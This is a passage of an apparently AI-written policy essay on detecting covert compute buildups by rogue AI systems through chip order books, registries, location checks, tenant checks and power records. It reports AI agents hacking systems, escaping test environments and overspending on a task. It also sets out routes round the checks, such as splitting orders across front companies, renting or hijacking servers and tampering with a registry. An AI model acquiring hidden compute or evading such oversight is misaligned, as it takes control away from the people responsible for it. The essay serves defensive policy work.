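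Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their agents had hacked into other systems (Egan 2026, *Godfather of AI*). In October, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut 2026) classed breaking into systems and breaking out of test environments as having already happened, but described full escape and the infiltration of organisations by AI insiders as still hypothetical.

Investigators found no sign that the agents were gathering resources for a long-term plan. Mixnews reports that the agents were trying extremely hard to finish their assigned task, and that OpenAI found no evidence that they had a global goal of their own. AISI reached a similar conclusion about its own agents, but cautioned that it couldn't be sure when they understood that they were dealing with real people.

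This is only partly reassuring, because an assigned task could also give an agent a reason to acquire hardware. An agent that will break into another company to solve a hard problem might also look for more computing power when the problem needs it. The agent that reportedly spent $78,000 had turned a request to check a user interface into a much bigger project, without any grand plan.

People may also see rogue AI where there isn't any. After outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator in November 2026, the homeland security secretary repeated a contact's theory that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the regulator linked its disruption to a router installation, while the two companies blamed a network-capacity problem and a software bug.

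### Is it a gain to push a buildup into smaller routes?

Supporters of monitoring order books can reply that it doesn't need to catch every buildup. If an AI system has to rent a few servers at a time or set up forty companies because a large order would attract attention, it will grow more slowly and involve more people. That gives its developer, the banks and others longer to notice.

How much this matters depends on the size of the buildup. The table estimates how many copies of a human-level AI system each of three sites could run. It uses the earlier estimates for the sites and Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 operations per second for one copy, and assumes that a covert buyer can order enough for 10 megawatts without standing out. An H100 can theoretically do nearly 20 times that many operations per second. The accelerators in the table are newer B200s, each equivalent to about two and a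 half H100s. If they achieve a fifth of their theoretical speed, each can run about ten copies.

| Total size | Accelerators | Number of 10-megawatt sites needed | Copies it could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 5,000, costing $170 million | 1 | About 50,000 |
| 100 MW | 50,000, costing $1.7 billion | 10 | About 500,000 |
| 1 GW | 500,000, costing $17 billion | 100 | About 5 million |

The gain is largest at 1 gigawatt, where the buyer would need a hundred front companies with a hundred buildings. Running them would take an enormous amount of work, and one mistake could expose part of the operation. At 100 megawatts the buyer needs ten sites, which is inconvenient but not much more than a small hotel chain manages. At 10 megawatts there is no gain, because the order wouldn't have stood out anyway.

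The last column is very uncertain, but it suggests that a 10-megawatt site may not be small, because fifty thousand copies working around the clock would be a large workforce. If each earned $10,000 a year after costs, together they would make $500 million a year, and could pay for the accelerators for another such site in about four months. Money would then limit growth less than the difficulty of buying hardware without attracting attention, which is a point in favour of watching orders.

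Slower growth also helps expose a buildup only if somebody is looking for it. A buildup that starts with 1,000 accelerators and doubles every six months would reach 40,000 in about 2.7 years. If avoiding large orders slowed the doubling to once a year, it would take 5.3 years. With a 20 percent chance per year that something other than an order exposes the buildup, the delay raises the total chance of exposure from 45 to 69 percent. With a 2 percent chance per year, the total rises only from about 5 to 10 percent.

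The delay could matter less if AI systems become more efficient, since the same 1,000 accelerators would then run more copies each year. An AI could avoid the delay altogether by hijacking computers instead of waiting for hardware deliveries, though most hijacked machines would be poor substitutes for a data center full of accelerators. IBTimes UK reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

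Long delivery times, as well as suppliers' vigilance, could push a buildup into smaller routes. A large gas turbine ordered today may not arrive until 2031, while a cloud company can often provide a few servers the same day. An AI system that needed computing power quickly would have good reason to rent servers even if turbine makers never questioned their buyers.

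## What would make order books a dependable means of detection?

Order books would expose more hidden buildups if an authority used them to account for chips, instead of waiting for a salesperson to find a customer suspicious. Accounting for a chip means knowing who bought it, where it is and who uses it. These facts can be checked for old customers as well as new ones.

### What outsiders can account for now

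Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, leaving about 4.5 million untraced. Koopmanschap and Barten divide these into 1.12 million attributed to China and 3.36 million that belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. They think further work could trace many of these, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. It is 25 times as many chips as the imaginary company wants, so it doesn't rule out much. The limit also assumes nobody knows who owns the hidden chips. The imaginary company bought its chips openly, so it would count as one of the smaller known companies and nobody would think they were missing.

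Knowing who owns chips is not enough to locate them. A cloud company can own hundreds of thousands of chips in dozens of buildings, many of them rented. Nobody doubted that Megaspeed had imported 136,000 chips, but Nvidia counted about 50,000 fewer at Megaspeed's sites.

Knowing where the chips are doesn't establish who uses them either, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out. DataSection's servers will have a Japanese owner, a location in Thailand and a US customer that may have customers of its own.

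### One office that sees every seller's orders

The simplest fix is to send the sellers' records to one government office. At present each seller sees only its own order book, and the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales only after becoming suspicious. If Nvidia, AMD and the server makers reported every large order each month, officials could add up purchases that a buyer had split among them. Resellers would have to report too, and each record would need to list the buyer's ultimate parent company, the delivery address and the chips' serial numbers.

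Combining suppliers' order books would help officials recognise patterns that no single supplier can see. It wouldn't help much against forty companies that each bought 1,000 accelerators, unless they shared something like an address, a director or a source of money.

The US government already tracks some foreign sales of this size. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that the department approved exports of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips to each of two companies, one Saudi and one Emirati. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The November 2026 rule also requires monthly reports on some sales to five countries.

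Congress may let the department collect much more information. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version of the Chip Security Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would let the department keep a record of exported AI chips, with the location and current end user of each one. The department could demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, makes, sells, distributes or exports the chips.

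However, the department wouldn't have to keep this record. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that it should be compulsory. Rehman has no legal background but seems right, since officials can't search a record they never made. Even a compulsory record would leave out the imaginary company's site in Texas, because Huizenga's text excludes chips inside the United States.

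### A record of each chip

A chip registry like the one Sastry and colleagues explored would record every transfer from the factory onwards. A chip that never reached a named site would be enough to start an inquiry.

Seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations. Three of the seven are surveys of verification methods, by Akash Wasil and colleagues (2024), Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025), and Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart (2025). All three also include satellite surveillance, whistleblower protections and challenge inspections, which inspectors can demand at a suspected site. They differ more on how to monitor the supply chain. Baker's survey includes tracking chip production but not financial intelligence. Wasil's includes financial intelligence and inspections of chip factories, and Scher and Thiergart's includes all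 three measures.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by Scher and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains one of the strictest versions, which would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A single server of eight B200s, roughly 20 H100-equivalents, would exceed the limit. To stay under it, the imaginary company would have to spread its 40,000 chips over more than 6,000 places.

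A registry would have to be extremely accurate to catch a buildup of this size. If a registry of 20.2 million chips were 99.8 percent accurate, it would still have wrong entries for about 40,000 of them. Honest mistakes would probably be scattered among many owners, so investigators could look for clusters of missing chips. But a patient buyer could try to collect chips a few at a time from many shipments.

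### Checking where chips are

A location check tests whether a chip is still where its owner says. In one version, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most about 800 kilometres there and back, and the chip must be within about 400 kilometres of the server.

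If a smuggler moved a chip from Kuala Lumpur to Shanghai, roughly 3,700 kilometres away, the chip's reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would take at least 37 milliseconds. The smuggler could delay the reply further but couldn't speed it up.

The server also needs proof that the right chip is answering. Otherwise a smuggler could leave one machine behind to reply for all the others. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can confirm cryptographically that chips from its two newest generations are genuine, according to TecnoAndroid. The customer installs a program that sends readings from its servers to Nvidia's cloud service.

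In early November 2026, Nvidia still didn't automatically receive location data from every customer using the software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November the company said it would make neoclouds outside the United States install the software, which so far covers more than 100,000 chips, or about half a percent of the 20.2 million. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it hasn't announced penalties for customers who don't comply.

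In public, the chip industry has been less confident about tracking. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the act, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do the tracking. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when asked to confirm it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

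The act is now close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to include it in the final defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

But the act may not require chips to send any signal. Huizenga's June text would also accept periodic audits at the customer's site, or periodic statements by a reliable company that all the chips are accounted for. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in the original bill.

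Rehman objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, and an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move things before they arrive. The Supermicro case strengthens this worry because prosecutors allege that members of the group deceived inspectors.

Location checks would be very useful against smugglers, but not against a buyer whose chips never move.

### Checks on tenants

An AI system could avoid all these controls on buyers by renting chips remotely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes remote access as the easiest option for companies that can't import chips, and it would be at least as convenient for an AI.

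Know-your-customer (KYC) rules could require cloud providers to check their large tenants. The November rule already requires exporters to ask about such checks at foreign data centers, and the Institute for Security and Technology expects a remote-access bill in Congress to require more of these checks. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include KYC for computing providers.

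Providers would also have to pool what they learn. A tenant that rented 1,000 accelerators from each of forty neoclouds would seem ordinary to each one. An office that received reports from all forty could see the total if the tenant used the same identity each time.

If a willing human acts for the AI, the checks would still identify only that person. AISI's tests also suggest that AI systems can pass some simple identity checks by themselves. But a cloud provider that becomes suspicious can cut off the tenant within minutes, whereas a chip seller can't take back chips it has already delivered.

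### A duty to report suspicious orders

A bank that suspects a customer of laundering money usually has to tell a government office. A similar duty for chip sellers would give a worried salesperson a place to report the suspicion. Koopmanschap and Barten's tables have no separate category for such a duty. The closest categories are financial intelligence and detecting illegal chip trade, each of which appears in two of the eight proposals.

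Experience with drug wholesalers is discouraging. American rules require them to report suspicious orders of controlled drugs, including orders that are unusually large or frequent. In 2017 McKesson agreed to pay $150 million to settle claims that it had failed to report such orders. The Justice Department said the company had processed more than 1.6 million orders in Colorado over about five years and reported 16 as suspicious. Sellers have little reason to report good customers unless they expect to be penalized for not doing so.

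Paying employees to report illegal sales might help when their managers won't report them. The Senate has passed a bill that would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected because of their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would also require BIS to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The maximum fine for an illegal sale the size of the imaginary company's would be about $2.8 billion. If that fine were collected, an employee who exposed the sale would receive at least $280 million.

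That is a strong incentive, but the fines are for export violations. An employee who suspected an AI system was behind the sale in Texas would get nothing, because the sale breaks no export rule. Sellers would need a new duty with its own warning signs, such as an owner who can't explain the company's plans or won't say who can shut down its systems. Some honest companies that rely heavily on AI would show the same signs.

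### Comparing purchases with a building

Records become more useful when officials can compare them with something physical. Suppose four server makers each report selling 10,000 B200s to the same company, with one data center. The data center has 10,000 square meters of floor space, and the local utility can supply it with 50 megawatts.

At 2 kilowatts per accelerator, including cooling, the purchased accelerators need 80 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a 10-megawatt facility takes up about 2,000 square metres, so this building has room for roughly 50 megawatts.

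| Evidence | Power | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' records | 80 MW needed | 40,000 bought |
| Utility connection | 50 MW available | 25,000 |
| Floor space of 10,000 m² | About 50 MW | About 25,000 |
| Difference | 30 MW | 15,000 |

The missing 15,000 accelerators equal about 37,500 H100-equivalents, well within the range that Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined operator might hide. No single seller could have found the gap, because the 10,000 chips each one sold would fit in the building, which has room for 25,000.

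There are many innocent explanations. The company may be storing the chips in a warehouse while it finishes a second building, or keeping them in a landlord's data center under the landlord's electricity contract. It may generate its own electricity, which wouldn't appear in the utility's records. It may have resold some chips legally. Newer racks also pack more computing into the same space, so floor area is a weaker guide than power.

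The estimate of 2 kilowatts could be wrong too. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that an H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, and that neither necessarily draws its rated power in use. For 40,000 chips, confusing the two models would change the estimate by 12 megawatts, not counting the rest of the server hardware. Sales records that name the model would remove this part of the uncertainty.

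The next step should therefore be to question the company, then visit if its answer isn't convincing. If the company says the chips are in a warehouse, an inspector can open some crates and check the serial numbers. A second visit six months later would be a better test, because accelerators lose value quickly and an honest owner would want them running by then.

This comparison could have raised questions about OBON well before prosecutors brought charges, because the company lacked the data-center space for its servers. Tom's Hardware reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian landlord ended the company's contract in April 2026 and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to someone else. That was enough for about 34,000 accelerators, so officials could also have asked where any chips in that space had gone.

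Officials can also start from a building and compare its electricity use with the order records. If a site draws 80 megawatts but the records show only 10,000 accelerators there, it may hold more that were ordered by other buyers. This comparison could reveal forty small purchases that ended up in one place, although the owner could say that most of the electricity was for other equipment.

Malaysia plans to collect much of the necessary information. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November that data centers would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. He said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported chips and then sent them abroad. The government has approved 117 data-center projects, of which 55 are operating, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).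 Some of the other 62 may well have equipment but no finished building to put it in.

The plan would also charge operators for electricity capacity they reserve but don't use, making it more expensive to keep an empty data center as cover. The minister hasn't said whether operators must disclose models and serial numbers or whether inspectors will visit. He has since limited the disclosure to chips covered by US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The government expects to present a related data-center bill to parliament in 2027.

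### Satellite and power data

Satellites can check whether a declared site exists and is roughly the right size. A cooling tower is a useful clue on a small building, because only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43 percent of larger buildings.

Electricity records can help because a data center uses a lot of power day and night, while an office uses much less after people go home. But many factories also run around the clock, and the electricity use of cryptocurrency mines could look similar to a data center's. The US government has identified 137 such mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts.

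Neither method is good at finding a small hidden site without a lead. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much electricity as a data center of that size. A sales record narrows the search because investigators can start with one company, its buildings and its electricity bills.

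### Secrecy, cost and lost sales

Sellers would object to handing over their customer lists, which are among their most valuable secrets. If they shared orders with each other, competition authorities might also suspect them of fixing prices or dividing up customers. Sending the orders only to a government office would avoid most of this problem. Royce Tan, an analyst at the Malaysian firm MBSB Research, says most data-center operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients, and he wants Malaysia to set up a secure way for operators to report.

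The office's database would list where every advanced chip is, making it a target for thieves and foreign armed forces. An AI system that broke into it could find out what investigators knew or change its own entry. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents makes this risk hard to dismiss. Sellers should keep their own original records so that officials can check the database against them.

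Nobody has published a reliable cost for the whole system, but inspecting large sites looks affordable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. Even at the upper end, annual visits to every site would number fewer than the roughly 1,500 checks BIS completed in the 2023 fiscal year. The true number of sites is probably higher, especially now, and counting thousands of chips takes longer than looking at one machine tool. Even so, the work would require only hundreds of inspectors.

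False alarms would be common because honest new customers far outnumber covert buyers. Comparing a company's chip purchases with its buildings should produce better alarms than judging customers by their history, since a company can clear itself by showing the missing chips. The comparison will work less well if officials treat every mismatch as evidence of guilt, because companies would then have a reason to hide ordinary delays.

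Strict sellers may also lose customers to less careful ones, as the DNA companies feared. Imposing the same duty on every seller at once would address this, and it is easier to do when so few companies make advanced chips. It will become harder if China produces good alternatives for export. Huizenga's text would let the Commerce Department waive the tracking requirements if they placed an "undue burden" on American competitiveness and enough foreign chips were available. This may be sensible trade policy, but it could remove the checks just when a covert buyer could also get chips from foreign sellers.

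### Old chips and smaller buildups

A new record of sales wouldn't show where the 20.2 million existing chips are. Huizenga's text mainly concerns chips exported or transferred abroad after the requirement begins. Fleet Intelligence is easier to extend because it also works with older chips such as the H100, but a hidden owner would have no reason to install it. The draft treaty would require countries to declare their existing chips and to use intelligence agencies and police to look for any they haven't declared.

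Old chips would gradually become a smaller share of the total. If the world's stock doubled every year, today's 20.2 million would make up a quarter of it after two years. That would help authorities track most computing power, but a hidden cluster of 40,000 old accelerators would still exist.

A falling need for hardware is a more serious problem. Suppose a dangerous AI system needs 40,000 accelerators today and better software halves that number every year. After three years it would need 5,000, which would draw about 10 megawatts. The satellite classifier missed every site below that level. After five years it would need 1,250, few enough to go unnoticed among ordinary sales.

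A registry would still work for small quantities, which is a good reason to start tracking early. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that as the amount of hardware needed fell, more people could break the rules and enforcement would cost more. Their analysis also leaves out consumer graphics cards, which might eventually be good enough. The draft treaty would restrict research into better AI algorithms to slow the fall in hardware requirements, but this restriction would be much harder to enforce than a limit on large purchases.

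### Who would run it?

In the United States, BIS would be the natural place to start because it already receives export records and has inspectors. It would need new powers over domestic sales, many more staff, and an explicit instruction to look for AI-directed buyers, without which it would keep looking for Chinese buyers.

Nvidia would have to supply much of the data, but it shouldn't run the system, because a company that profits from a sale shouldn't be the only one checking what happened to the goods. Nvidia's chief executive said of Megaspeed that the company had "counted every one" of its chips, despite the gap journalists had found.

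An American office would also need help to inspect a site in Malaysia or China. The draft treaty would create a council led by the United States and China, with a technical body to coordinate the checks. Both countries could also gather their own evidence, since neither would trust the other to report honestly. According to the draft, the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet. National offices could begin by comparing records of cross-border sales, as Johari has offered to do when the US government asks about particular sites.

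Whoever ran the monitoring system would need the power to stop deliveries and shut down a site, and would also have to check how the chips were being used. The treaty's inspectors would first distinguish training new AI systems from running existing ones. An AI system that used the chips only to run more copies of itself would not be training a new one, and the treaty often allows running existing systems. Inspectors would therefore need to know which systems a site was running, for whom, and which people could change or stop the work.

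If the imaginary company had to give this information to someone who could test it, its honest paperwork would no longer be enough. Its owner would have to show that he really controlled the site, which would be difficult if he only did what an AI system told him, although he might learn to appear to be in charge.

### Would turbine and transformer orders help?

Turbine orders would help mainly in detecting sites that generate their own electricity. In the example above, investigators would know where to look for the missing 15,000 accelerators if they found a record of a 30-megawatt generator delivered to another address. Without the chip records, the same order would be very weak evidence, because thousands of ordinary customers buy generators of that size.

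Koopmanschap and Barten list no policy category that covers orders for power equipment, although five of the eight proposals include monitoring power consumption. An authority would learn more from permits, gas connections and utility records than from asking every engine dealer for a list of customers. Those records also cover second-hand and leased machines.

A law that President Trump signed on 3 December 2026 could provide some of this information. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) reports that federal regulators will require new data centers to have plans either to pay for the extra electricity they need or to build their own supply. The rule is meant to protect other customers from higher bills, but an office with the chip sellers' records could check them against these plans. But a company that called its data center a factory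 might never file one.

Transformer orders would add even less, because a utility's connection requests already identify the customer. For very large sites, a transformer's delivery might help confirm that construction was on schedule, but a satellite photograph could usually show this too.
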